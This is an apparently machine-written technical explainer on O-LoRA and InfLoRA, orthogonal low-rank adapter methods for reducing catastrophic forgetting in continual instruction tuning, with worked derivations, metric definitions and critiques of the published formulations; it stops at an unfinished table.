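# Orthogonal low-rank adapters for continual instruction tuning of language models

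## Continual customization, low-rank adapters and forgetting

Orthogonal low-rank adapters are a way to fine-tune a language model on a series of tasks while preserving what it learned from earlier ones. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, such as a company's support tickets or data labelled under a new scheme. Training on a new task can make the model worse at earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. O-LoRA and InfLoRA are designed to prevent this by giving each task a small set of new weights and keeping those weights out of the directions that earlier tasks rely on.

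Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed how severe forgetting can be in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, the paper that introduced O-LoRA. They trained T5-large, an open text-to-text model, on fifteen tasks in a row. One of their sequences starts with classifying the sentiment of Yelp and Amazon reviews, later moves to labeling the topics of Wikipedia entries, news stories and Yahoo questions, and has question answering over short passages near the end. Accuracy averaged 78.1% when they fine-tuned a separate model for each task, but only 1.9% at the end of training when they retrained one small adapter on each task in turn.

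That second number is too low to be explained by forgetting alone. The last task in the sequence is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, so guessing would score around 50% on it and add more than three points to a fifteen-task average. The model had apparently stopped giving usable answers even on the task it had just been trained on, so training seems to have broken down altogether. On sequences of four tasks, the same procedure scored 43.7%, compared with 70.0% for separate models, which is a more believable loss.

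Newer chat models also forget, but by very different amounts. In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on eight datasets with one reused adapter. Its final average score was 12.7, and its scores on earlier tasks had fallen about 46 points since it was trained on them. With the same method, Baichuan2-7B's scores on earlier tasks fell by only 9 points.

### Tasks that arrive as instructions

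These experiments use continual instruction tuning, which Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) formally defined in *CITB*. A single model has to learn tasks $t_1, \dots, t_T$ in order, and each task has a written instruction and its own training, validation and test examples. While the model trains on one task, it cannot use the training data of earlier tasks, except for a small stored sample. *Towards Automatic Continual Learning* (2025) and Wang, Chen and colleagues forbid even the stored sample. Wang, Chen and colleagues also don't tell the model at test time which task an example belongs to.

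One long instruction from Zhang and colleagues defines the task (answer a question using words from a given sentence), then gives a correct and an incorrect answer and explains each. The shorter O-LoRA instructions contain a one-line question, a list of allowed answers, and the text. The instructions for reviews and for topic labels differ by little more than the word "sentiment" or "topic", so a model that has drifted can easily answer the wrong question.

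The starting model also matters. Zhang and colleagues tuned a small T5 model on a mix of 100 instruction tasks before training it on the task sequence. Plain sequential fine-tuning then did about as well as established continual-learning methods, and sometimes better. Forgetting is therefore a weaker reason to use such methods when the model already follows instructions well.

The obvious remedy is replay, which means storing some examples from earlier tasks and mixing them into later training. In *TRACE*, replaying 10% of past data, along with some general instruction data, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 12.7 to 55.5 and slightly improved its scores on earlier tasks. But the stored examples may contain personal information, and each new round of training takes more compute as the number of past tasks grows. Orthogonal adapters are meant to reduce forgetting without the old data.

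### LoRA, and which letter means what

A layer of a neural network multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving $W$ frozen and training a narrow detour beside it:

$$h = Wx + ABx$$

If the input $x$ has $d_{in}$ numbers and the output has $d_{out}$, then $W$ is $d_{out} \times d_{in}$, $B$ is $r \times d_{in}$, and $A$ is $d_{out} \times r$, where the rank $r$ is small. The adapter first takes the dot product of $x$ with each of the $r$ rows of $B$, then uses the resulting $r$ numbers as weights to add up the $r$ columns of $A$. So what the adapter adds to the output depends on $x$ only through those $r$ numbers, and it is always a mixture of the same $r$ columns.

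*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 as a typical width and 8 as a typical rank. A square weight matrix of that width has $4096 \times 4096 = 16{,}777{,}216$ entries, while its adapter has $8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$, or 1/256 as many. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues report a 35 MB file for each customized version, compared with 350 GB for a full copy, when they use rank 4 and adapt only two kinds of matrix in the attention layers.

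Training starts with $A$ at zero and $B$ random. The product $AB$ is then zero, and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until the first update. (Implementations usually also multiply $ABx$ by a constant, which changes nothing in the geometry.)

Papers differ in which adapter matrix they call $A$ and which they call $B$. Hu and colleagues denote the update by $BA$, so their $B$ writes to the output, and many later papers and some software follow them. Wang, Chen and colleagues use $AB$, as do Liang and Li (2024) in *InfLoRA*, so their $A$ writes to the output. In either notation, the $d_{out} \times r$ matrix writes to the output and the $r \times d_{in}$ matrix reads the input.

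Since $AB$ has the same shape as $W$, the finished adapter can go straight into the weights, $W \leftarrow W + AB$. This is merging. The merged model runs as fast as the original, and subtracting $AB$ restores the old weights. After $T$ tasks with an adapter each, the merged matrix is

$$W + A_1B_1 + A_2B_2 + \dots + A_TB_T.$$

This sum applies to every input, whether or not the adapters are merged. Suppose the first adapter learned to classify reviews and the third learned question answering. Freezing the first adapter keeps $A_1B_1$ unchanged, but a review now also passes through the third adapter, which adds $A_3B_3x$, so the old answer can still change. Routing avoids this by choosing adapters separately for each input, but it needs a way to make that choice. The orthogonal methods keep the sum and try to make the extra term harmless.

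### Orthogonality on a sheet of paper

An arrow on a map can be written as a pair of numbers, how far it goes east and how far it goes north. The dot product of two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so $(3,4)\cdot(1,0) = 3\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 0 = 3$. When the dot product is zero, the arrows are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, like east and north.

Suppose moving the model's weights east or west would disturb an old task, but moving them north or south would not. Training on the new task alone would move the weights by $(3,4)$. The projection of this step onto the east–west line is $(3,0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0,4)$, which points due north. The remaining step is shorter, 4 units instead of 5, but still helps the new task. If the original step had pointed due east, nothing would have been left.

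The east–west line is a subspace, the set of all points reachable by combining some given direction vectors, in this case just one. Two directions give a plane. A rank-8 adapter has up to eight directions on its output side and up to eight on its input side, and each set spans a subspace of a space with thousands of dimensions. Projection still works the same way, one direction at a time, as long as the stored directions are orthogonal to each other.

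### Where the idea came from

The recipe of subtracting whatever overlaps with the past is older than LoRA. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, applied it to all the weights of a small image classifier. A gradient is the list of how much some quantity changes per small change in each weight. Once a task is finished, their method takes a sample of its training examples and computes, for each one, the gradient of the model's score for the correct class. A small step along that gradient changes the prediction most. A small step at right angles to it leaves the prediction alone, to a first approximation. The method stores these gradients, makes them orthogonal to one another as vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and corrects each new training gradient $g$ before using it:

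$$\tilde g = g - \sum_i \frac{g \cdot v_i}{v_i \cdot v_i}\, v_i$$

They proved that a small enough step against $\tilde g$ still reduces the new task's loss, unless $\tilde g$ is zero. They stored gradients of the output rather than the loss because the loss gradient is nearly zero on examples the model already fits well, so it carries little information about what to protect.

The test used handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. After five tasks, the method that stored gradients had 79.5% accuracy on the first task, compared with 60.6% for ordinary sequential training and 93.2% for training on all tasks together. A method that stored 200 old examples per task reached 85.5%.

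The guarantee holds only locally. The stored gradients describe the model as it was when the old task ended, and they become less accurate as the weights move. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates hurt. The rule also discards too much, because strict orthogonality removes overlap that helps old tasks as well as overlap that harms them. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) had used stored examples to correct a step only when it would raise the loss on an old task, so steps that helped old tasks could go through.

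For language models, the main obstacle is storage. Each stored gradient has one number per weight, and Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 gradients per task. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 1.4 trillion numbers per task, or about 2.8 TB at two bytes each. The model itself takes 14 GB. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing such gradients prohibitive in deep learning generally, and Wang, Chen and colleagues give the same reason for wanting a substitute.

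Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, found that much less needs to be stored. In a layer that computes $Wx$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the error signal passed back from the next layer. Every row of that gradient is a multiple of $x$, so the updates a task makes to a layer lie in the span of the inputs the layer receives. A record of those inputs is therefore enough.

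After each task, their method runs a sample of its training data through the network and collects the inputs to each layer. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a cloud of vectors, then picks the fewest directions that account for a set share of the total, 95% or 99% in one of their experiments. These go into a matrix $M$ with one direction per column. For the next task, the gradient $G$ of each layer becomes

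$$G - GMM^{\top}.$$

If an old input $x$ lies entirely within the stored directions, the resulting update $\Delta W$ gives $\Delta W x = 0$, so the layer's response to that input does not change. Unlike Farajtabar's argument, this does not depend on small steps. Any change in the layer's response to old inputs comes from the few percent of those inputs that the stored directions miss.

For any one layer, $M$ can have at most as many columns as the input has dimensions, so its memory use is bounded however many tasks arrive. On scrambled digits, Saha and colleagues used about 400 times less memory than orthogonal gradient descent and scored 93.9% against 82.6%. But later tasks cannot use the stored directions, which limits learning. After five unrelated image datasets, 78% of the space was closed to new updates. Saha and colleagues note that no new learning is possible once the space is full.

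Both adapter methods build on this work. O-LoRA assumes, but does not prove, that after fine-tuning on a task, the columns of the adapter's $A$ already summarize the directions that task used. InfLoRA records input directions, as Saha and colleagues do, and uses them to choose $B$.

### Scoring a sequence

Three measures recur in this literature, and all come from one table of scores. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and $b_j$ for the score on task $j$ before the sequence starts. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato took $b_j$ from a randomly initialised network; for a pretrained language model, its untuned score is the natural equivalent. Their definitions, for $T$ tasks, are:

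$$\text{Average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

$$\text{Backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} (R_{T,j} - R_{j,j})$$

$$\text{Forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T} (R_{j-1,j} - b_j)$$

Here are made-up scores for a model tuned on reviews, then topic labels, then question answering:

| State of the model | Reviews | Topic labels | Question answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
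| Before tuning | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| After reviews | 90 | 28 | 52 |
| After topic labels | 72 | 88 | 54 |
| After question answering | 60 | 76 | 80 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, $(60 + 76 + 80)/3 = 72$. Backward transfer compares the bottom row with each task's score just after its own training. Reviews fell from 90 to 60 and topic labels from 88 to 76, so backward transfer is $(-30 - 12)/2 = -21$, where the negative sign means forgetting. Forward transfer measures whether earlier training helped with a task the model had not yet trained on. Before the model trained on them, topic labels rose from 20 to 28 and question answering from 50 to 54, so forward transfer is $(8 + 4)/2 = 6$.

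Papers compute these metrics differently, so their numbers are comparable only after checking the formulas. Zhang and colleagues leave out the baseline $b_j$, which changes the forward transfer from 6 to 41. In *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023), the main forward-transfer figure is the average score on each new task right after training on it, which is 84 for this table. The formula printed in *TRACE* divides the backward-transfer sum by $T$ instead of $T-1$, so $-21$ would become $-14$.

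Backward transfer can also be good when accuracy is low. As *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) points out, a method can score well on it by holding back learning on the current task. If the model in the table had stopped learning after the reviews, its scores would have stayed at 90, 28 and 52. Its backward transfer would have been zero, meaning no forgetting, but its average accuracy would have been about 57 instead of 72.

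## How O-LoRA and InfLoRA build their adapters

O-LoRA and InfLoRA both add one adapter per task to the sum $W + A_1B_1 + \dots + A_TB_T$, but they differ in how they keep a new adapter's directions from overlapping with those of earlier adapters. O-LoRA trains both factors of the new adapter and adds a penalty for overlap to the training loss. InfLoRA computes the input-side factor $B_t$ before training, freezes it, and trains only $A_t$.

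### What O-LoRA does when a task arrives

O-LoRA's adapters sit in the attention layers, where each token (a word or piece of a word) takes in information from other tokens. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by a query matrix, a key matrix and a value matrix to get the token's query, key and value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them, and the value determines what that information is. In the section that defines the method, Wang and colleagues say they adapt only the query and value matrices. Elsewhere in the paper they name the key and value matrices, without explaining the difference.

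For task $t$, each adapted matrix gets a new pair $A_t, B_t$. The pretrained weights and all earlier pairs stay frozen but active, so the new pair is trained to add to their output. In the T5 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained for one epoch on each task with a batch size of 64.

So far this is ordinary LoRA with a new adapter for each task. O-LoRA adds a penalty on overlap between the new adapter and the directions that earlier tasks used, and it takes those directions from the earlier adapters.

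### Old adapters in place of old gradients

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the columns of a trained $A_i$ span roughly the same subspace as the gradients of task $i$, so they don't need to store gradients as orthogonal gradient descent does. Their reason is that fine-tuning a large pretrained model changes its weights mostly within a low-dimensional subspace, which is also why LoRA works. The few directions an adapter learns should therefore be the ones the task needed.

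In a model with 32 layers, two adapted matrices per layer, a width of 4096 and adapters of rank 8, the columns of $A_t$ contain $32 \times 2 \times 8 \times 4096 \approx 2.1$ million numbers per task. Storing them takes about 4 MB at two bytes each, instead of terabytes for gradients.

Wang and colleagues offer one piece of indirect evidence for the hypothesis. O-LoRA's average accuracy on a small T5 model changed by only about a point between rank 2 and rank 16, and they conclude that the gradient space has few dimensions. But that result concerns how many directions a model needs to learn a task. The hypothesis also requires those directions to be the ones along which a later change would do damage. If some of the pretrained model's weights were already correct for the old task, training the adapter would not have needed to change them, yet training on a later task could still change them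 and hurt performance on the old one.

### The penalty

Since $A_i$ and $A_t$ are both $d_{out} \times r$, the product $A_i^\top A_t$ is a small $r \times r$ table. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the dot product of column $j$ of the old factor with column $k$ of the new one. The table is all zeros exactly when every new column is orthogonal to every old column. O-LoRA adds up the squares of the entries:

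$$L_{orth}(A_i, A_t) = \sum_{j,k} \big( (A_i^\top A_t)_{jk} \big)^2$$

Training minimizes this sum for every earlier task $i$ along with the error on the new task. As Wang and colleagues print the objective, though, its signs clash:

$$\sum_{x,y \in D_t} \log p(y \mid x) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i<t} L_{orth}(A_i, A_t)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the correct answers, which training should raise. The second is the penalty, which training should lower. Maximizing the whole expression would reward overlap, and minimizing it would make correct answers less likely. Changing the sign of the first term gives a proper loss to minimize:

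$$L_t = -\sum_{x,y \in D_t} \log p(y \mid x) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i<t} L_{orth}(A_i, A_t)$$

When several matrices have adapters, the penalty sums over those matrices as well as over earlier adapters. A re-implementation in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) adds this sum, multiplied by a weight, to the training loss.

To see how the penalty works, suppose the old adapter has one output column, $(1,0)$, and the new adapter's column is currently $(3,4)$. Their dot product is 3, so the penalty is $3^2 = 9$. With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, its gradient with respect to the new column is $2 \times 0.5 \times 3 \times (1,0) = (3,0)$. Gradient descent on the penalty alone would therefore shrink the first component and leave the second unchanged until the column reached $(0,4)$, the same result as subtracting the column's projection onto the old one.

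Suppose the task loss also pulls the column east, with a constant strength of 1. The penalty pulls back with strength $2\lambda_1$ times the remaining eastward length, so they balance at 1 unit east when $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and at 0.1 units when $\lambda_1 = 5$. Increasing $\lambda_1$ shrinks the overlap but never brings it to zero. O-LoRA's constraint is therefore a trade-off between task loss and overlap, and a task that benefits a lot from an old direction will keep some of it.

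The penalty can also fall without any change in the directions the new adapter writes in, because it uses raw dot products instead of angles. If training halves every entry of $A_t$ and doubles every entry of $B_t$, the penalty falls to a quarter of its value, but the product $A_tB_t$ and the model's behaviour stay the same. To avoid this problem, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* measures overlap by first replacing each adapter's directions with unit-length, mutually orthogonal vectors spanning the same subspace. It then sums the squared dot products between two such sets and divides by the smaller rank, which gives 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one contains the other.

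### Two weights, one of them undefined

Wang and colleagues used $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ for every task in their four-task sequences but varied it in the fifteen-task sequences. One of these used 0.5 for the first eleven tasks and 5 for the last four, and another used 0.02 for its third task. The 2026 re-implementation, which trained one rank-16 adapter for each fact the model had to memorize, used 0.005. This value was chosen on five calibration facts because it reduced overlap without lowering accuracy. There is probably no standard value, since the size of the penalty depends on the lengths of the columns as well as their directions.

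The appendix to the O-LoRA paper lists a second weight, $\lambda_2$, which does not appear in the main text. It is zero in the four-task sequences. In the fifteen-task sequences it ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 for some tasks and is zero for the others. Wang and colleagues never define the term that it multiplies. The term may be a penalty on the size of the new adapter's weights, since they set weight decay, the usual way of keeping weights small, to zero. Such a penalty would also limit the rescaling loophole. Without a definition of this term, the objective in the main text is not enough to reproduce the long-sequence results.

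### Merging and what it leaves behind

O-LoRA can merge each finished adapter into the weights and discard $B_i$, but it must keep $A_i$, because the penalty for each later task uses every earlier $A_i$ and these cannot be recovered from the merged matrix. Storage therefore grows by $r$ columns per adapted matrix with each task.

Wang and colleagues claim that O-LoRA adds no training overhead because it only modifies the loss. This is nearly right. With fourteen earlier tasks, rank 8 and width 4096, computing all the dot products for one matrix takes $14 \times 8 \times 8 \times 4096 \approx 3.7$ million multiplications per training step, compared with 16.8 million to pass a single token through that matrix once.

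### Which factor does O-LoRA constrain?

O-LoRA's penalty, as printed, acts on the output-side factor, whose columns span the adapter's outputs. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (Cao and Wu, 2025) also describes O-LoRA's penalty as acting on this $d_{out} \times r$ factor. It presents O-LoRA as the starting point for its own method, OLieRA, which scales the existing weights entry by entry instead of adding an update to them.

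Liu, Fang and He (2026), in *CoDe-LoRA*, describe a different constraint. They apply it to the $r \times d_{in}$ factor, the rows that the adapter reads with. With $B$ as the input-side factor, their version of O-LoRA's condition is

$$B_iB_t^\top = 0 \quad \text{for all } i < t.$$

The re-implementation in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* also penalizes the input side.

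The output-side and input-side conditions are different methods. Suppose the old adapter has $A_1 = (1,0)^\top$ and $B_1 = (1,0)$, so it reads the first coordinate of an input and writes to the first coordinate of the output. For the old input $x = (1,0)^\top$, it adds $(1,0)^\top$ to the output. Under the output-side condition, the new adapter must write to the second coordinate, so $A_2 = (0,1)^\top$, but it may read anything, including the first coordinate with $B_2 = (1,0)$. It then adds $(0,1)^\top$ to the output for the old input, which is orthogonal to the old adapter's contribution but still changes the output. Under the input-side condition, the new adapter must read the second coordinate, so $B_2 = (0,1)$. Then $B_2x = 0$, and the new adapter adds nothing for this old input, whatever $A_2$ is.

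The input-side condition does not give this result for an old input outside the directions the old adapter reads. For example, an input of $(1,1)$ would still pass through the new adapter.

The confusion probably comes from conflicting notation. A programmer who tries to make the $A$ matrices orthogonal in software where $A$ is the input-side factor will penalize the input side without noticing any error.

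Liu and colleagues trained rank-10 O-LoRA adapters with the penalty weight at 0.5 and again at 0, keeping the data, training schedule and random seed the same. For each new update, they measured the share of its squared entries that lay in the subspace the earlier adapters read from. The share was 5.05% to 5.63% without the penalty and 0.47% to 0.64% with it. A penalty on the output side would not directly cause that drop, so the version of O-LoRA they ran almost certainly constrains the input side. The remaining half a percent is expected because the constraint is soft.

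The original O-LoRA results may not have come from an input-side penalty. Wang and colleagues released their code, but the conflicting descriptions leave it uncertain which factor the code penalizes. Checking the shape of the matrix in its penalty term would settle this, since $r \times d_{in}$ means the input side and $d_{out} \times r$ the output side. This matters for interpreting the published scores, because a proof about the printed equation may not apply to the code that produced them.

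### InfLoRA chooses the input side before training

Liang and Li state clearly that InfLoRA constrains the input-side factor. It does so by construction, with no penalty in the loss. They designed it for image classifiers, and their base model is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Each task adds new image classes, and at test time the model must choose among all the classes so far without knowing which task an image came from. The adapters go on the key and value matrices of every attention layer.

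For each new task, and for each adapted matrix, InfLoRA does the following:

1. Run the new task's data through the current model and collect the vectors that enter the matrix, as columns of $H_t$.
2. Remove whatever lies in the stored subspace of old inputs. If the columns of $M_t$ are an orthonormal basis for that subspace (unit length and mutually orthogonal), this means computing $\hat H_t = H_t - M_tM_t^\top H_t$. For the first task nothing is stored, so $\hat H_1 = H_1$.
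3. Apply a singular value decomposition to $\hat H_t^\top$ and take the $r$ directions with the largest singular values as the rows of $B_t$. Freeze $B_t$.
4. Set $A_t$ to zero and train only $A_t$ on the new task.
5. Add the new task's main input directions to the stored subspace.
6. Merge, $W_t = W_{t-1} + A_tB_t$, and discard the pair.

Suppose a layer takes three-dimensional inputs, and the stored subspace of old inputs is the line through $(1,0,0)$. The new task's inputs are $(3,4,0)$, $(1,2,0)$ and $(2,0,1)$. Removing the stored direction leaves $(0,4,0)$, $(0,2,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The strongest remaining direction is the second axis, with singular value $\sqrt{16+4} \approx 4.5$, compared with 1 for the third axis. At rank 1, InfLoRA therefore sets $B_t = (0,1,0)$.

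An old input such as $(5,0,0)$ gives $B_tx = 0$, so nothing the new adapter learns can affect it. The first new input gives 4, so the adapter can respond to it. The third new input also gives 0, so the rank-1 adapter cannot respond to it. A higher rank would fix that but add parameters. Liang and Li used validation data to choose among ranks 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30, and selected 10 for all three of their image datasets.

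Liang and Li want $B_t$ to meet two requirements. Its rows should be orthogonal to the old tasks' inputs, so that training doesn't disturb those tasks. They should also lie in the span of the new task's inputs, so that the adapter's few directions are useful for learning. Dropping either requirement lowered accuracy in their tests. The subtraction in step 2 guarantees the first requirement but only approximates the second, although Liang and Li claim both. For example, if the only new input is $(3,4)$ and the stored direction is $(1,0)$, subtraction gives $(0,4)$, which is not a multiple of $(3,4)$. In this case, only the zero vector meets both requirements exactly.

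The approximation is probably better than an exact intersection, which could leave nothing to train. The subtraction keeps the part of each new input that the old tasks did not use.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

Liang and Li use a short result to justify training only $A_t$. The result connects the adapter to older methods that project the gradients of the full weight matrix.

**Proposition 1.** Fine-tuning $A_t$ is equivalent to fine-tuning the weight matrix $W$ within the subspace spanned by the rows of $B_t$.

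For the proof, let $h$ be the input to the layer and $e = W_th$ its output. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $e$, and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. If training adjusted $W$ directly, the chain rule would give the gradient $gh^\top$, and one step would change the composed matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\alpha\, g h^\top.$$

If training adjusts $A_t$ instead, the layer's output depends on $A_t$ through $A_tB_th$, so the gradient is $g(B_th)^\top = gh^\top B_t^\top$. One step gives

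$$\Delta A_t = -\alpha\, g h^\top B_t^\top.$$

The composed matrix contains $A_tB_t$, so it changes by

$$\Delta A_t B_t = -\alpha\, g h^\top B_t^\top B_t = \Delta W\, B_t^\top B_t.$$

The matrix $B_t^\top B_t$ projects each row of $\Delta W$ onto the span of the rows of $B_t$, which completes the proof.

The last step requires the rows of $B_t$ to be orthonormal. Liang and Li don't state this in the proof, but the singular value decomposition in step 3 guarantees it. With the random $B$ of ordinary LoRA, $B^\top B$ would also stretch the update by different amounts in different directions.

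The equivalence holds for plain gradient descent. Liang and Li trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, so their training runs don't exactly match projected training of $W$. With any optimizer, though, every row of $\Delta A_tB_t$ is a linear combination of the rows of $B_t$, so the update always stays in the chosen subspace.

The same algebra explains why $B_t$ has to stay frozen. Its gradient would be $A_t^\top gh^\top$, whose rows are all multiples of the full input $h$, including the part that overlaps with old tasks. Training $B_t$ would therefore bring back the directions that step 2 removed.

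Under plain gradient descent, every step changes the columns of $A_i$ by multiples of the error signal $g$ and the rows of $B_i$ by multiples of the input $h$. In O-LoRA's record of a finished task, the columns of $A_i$ are therefore mixtures of the task's error signals, and the rows of $B_i$ are mixtures of its inputs plus the random values that $B_i$ started with. An input-side O-LoRA penalty is thus a rough version of what InfLoRA does, with the old adapter's rows in place of a measured set of inputs.

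### DualGPM, the memory behind InfLoRA

InfLoRA has no access to the old tasks' data, so it keeps a summary of their inputs using DualGPM (dual gradient projection memory), which the same two authors published in 2023. DualGPM extends the gradient projection memory of Saha and colleagues, which stores the main input directions of past tasks.

After each task, DualGPM splits the task's inputs into the part that lies in the stored subspace and the remainder. It applies a singular value decomposition to the remainder and adds the fewest directions needed for the subspace to capture at least a share $\epsilon_{th}$ of the inputs' summed squared length. For example, if the stored subspace captures 90%, $\epsilon_{th}$ is 96%, and the strongest directions in the remainder capture 5%, 3% and 1%, DualGPM adds the first two, which brings the total to 98%.

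The stored subspace grows with each task, and the free space orthogonal to it shrinks. For a layer with 768 inputs, their dimensions add up to 768. DualGPM stores a basis for whichever is smaller, so it never stores more than 384 directions. Once the free space is smaller, step 2 of InfLoRA projects the new inputs onto it directly, $\hat H_t = M_t^\perp (M_t^\perp)^\top H_t$, which gives the same result as subtracting their projection onto the stored subspace. From then on, DualGPM updates its memory by removing the latest task's directions from the free space.

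The stopping rule for that deletion in the InfLoRA supplement looks like a mistake. It limits the part of the inputs that DualGPM removes from the free space to a share $1 - \epsilon_{th}$. With a threshold of 98%, DualGPM would remove at most 2% of the inputs and leave most of the new task unprotected. To match the rule for adding directions, the limit should apply to the part that remains in the free space.

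Liang and Li raise the threshold as the sequence goes on:

$$\epsilon_{th} = \epsilon + \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,t}{T}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a starting value, 0.98 or 0.95 depending on the dataset. With $\epsilon = 0.95$ and ten tasks, the threshold is 95.5% after the first task and 97.5% after the fifth. Low thresholds early on leave more room for later tasks but protect the first ones less. Under this schedule, the free space stayed well above zero in every reported layer. But the formula uses $T$, the total number of tasks. Someone who customizes a model whenever a new need comes up doesn't know $T$ and would need another rule.

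The memory also complicates the claim that InfLoRA stays small. Liang and Li point out that the number of added parameters is always that of one adapter, because each adapter merges into the weights after training. For their vision transformer, with 12 layers of width 768 and adapters of rank 10, that is 368,640 numbers, not counting the stored directions. The key and value matrices of a layer receive the same inputs, so they can share one set of directions, which has at most $384 \times 768 = 294{,}912$ numbers. Over 12 layers the memory could reach about 3.5 million numbers, nearly ten times the size of the adapter.

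In a language model of width 4096, InfLoRA's limit would be $2048 \times 4096 \approx 8.4$ million numbers per layer. At rank 8, O-LoRA's record for one adapted matrix would reach that size after 256 tasks. O-LoRA is therefore likely to store less over short task sequences, but InfLoRA's memory stays bounded however many tasks are added.

### Soft and fixed constraints

InfLoRA's training loss also reflects its image setting. An image classifier has a separate output for each class, and Liang and Li compute the loss only over the current task's classes because this usually works better for adapter methods. This loss doesn't carry over directly to a language model, which draws every answer from one shared vocabulary, so two tasks may both have "true" and "false" as answers. The construction of $B_t$ still carries over because it needs only a linear layer and a sample of its inputs.

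For language models, the main practical difference is when each method applies its constraint. O-LoRA balances the penalty against the new task's loss at every training step, so the final overlap depends on $\lambda_1$ and on how much the new task benefits from the old directions. InfLoRA applies its constraint before the first step, so the rows of $B_t$ stay orthogonal to the stored directions throughout training, however much the new task would benefit from them. They can overlap only with the few percent of old inputs that the memory leaves out.

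| | O-LoRA | InfLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stores from earlier tasks | The penalized factor of every earlier adapter | One set of input directions per layer |
| Growth of that storage | $r$ directions per adapted matrix per task | Up to half the input width, then shrinks |
| Frozen during training | $W$ and all earlier adapters | $W$ with earlier adapters merged in, and $B_t$ |
| Trained | $A_t$ and $B_t$ | $A_t$ only |
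| Side under constraint | Output side as printed, input side in some later versions | Input side |
| Type of constraint | Soft, a penalty in the loss | Fixed in advance, through the choice of $B_t$ |
| Adapted matrices | Query and value (key and value in one passage) | Key and value |
| Original use | Language models trained on instructions | Image classifiers |

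## What orthogonality guarantees in theory

A new adapter can be orthogonal to every earlier adapter and still change the model's answers on an old task. Calculating the change in the old task's loss shows why this happens and which constraint prevents it.

### The change in an old task's loss

Take one example from an old task. Let $h$ be its input to an adapted layer, and let $\delta$ be its error signal there, the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the layer's output. A new adapter adds $A_tB_th$ to that output. To first order, the loss changes by the dot product of the error signal with the added vector:

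$$\Delta L \approx \delta^\top A_tB_th = (A_t^\top \delta)\cdot(B_th)$$

Both vectors on the right have $r$ entries. The entries of $B_th$ measure how strongly the old input drives each direction the adapter reads, and the entries of $A_t^\top\delta$ measure how much the old loss depends on each direction it writes. The first-order change vanishes if $B_th = 0$ or $A_t^\top\delta = 0$. For a whole task, the changes add up over its examples. Some may cancel, but a method without the old data can't ensure that they do.

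The condition $B_th = 0$ gives the stronger guarantee, because the layer's output on that example does not change, however large $A_t$ becomes. If only $A_t^\top\delta = 0$, the output still changes, and the loss can rise through its curvature. Suppose the old loss is half the squared distance between the layer's output and a target, and the model already hits the target. Then $\delta = 0$, so every possible adapter meets the second condition, yet an adapter that moves the output by one unit raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. The usual case is close to this one, because a model that has just finished training on a task has small error signals on it.

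InfLoRA is designed to meet the first condition and does so for any old input within the stored directions. But an old input usually also has a part $h_\perp$ outside those directions, which changes the output by $A_tB_th_\perp$. This change is bounded but not zero. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) likewise claims only a bounded change for a similar method, which confines updates to the weakest directions of old inputs. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) keeps 99% of the inputs' squared length and describes the leftover as small. But a leftover with 1% of the squared length has 10% of the length, and at a 95% threshold it has about 22%, so a new adapter with large weights could noticeably change the output.

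O-LoRA as published aims at the second condition indirectly, through the constraint $A_i^\top A_t = 0$ for each earlier adapter $i$. If the old error signal is a combination of an earlier adapter's columns, $\delta = A_ic$, then $A_t^\top\delta = A_t^\top A_ic = 0$. The constraint does not protect any part of $\delta$ outside the span of those columns. Plain gradient descent builds the columns of $A_i$ from the old task's error signals, which is a reason to expect some coverage. But a rank-8 adapter has only eight columns to represent thousands of error signals. Those signals also come from training on the old task, whereas the ones that matter are those of the model at the start of the new task.

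The penalty further weakens the guarantee because it rarely reaches zero. *DevFD* (2025), which applies orthogonal adapters to detecting forged faces, argues that the orthogonality condition must hold strictly throughout training. But only the finished adapter affects the old task, so a temporary overlap would not harm it.

### An example in three dimensions

Let the old input be $h = (1,1,0)$. The earlier adapter has $B_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $A_1 = (1,0,0)^\top$, so it reads from and writes to the first coordinate. The new adapter has $A_2 = (0,1,0)^\top$, which is orthogonal to $A_1$. The table gives the result for three choices of $B_2$.

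| $B_2$ | Output-side overlap $A_1^\top A_2$ | Input-side overlap $B_1B_2^\top$ | Response $B_2h$ | Change in output on $h$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
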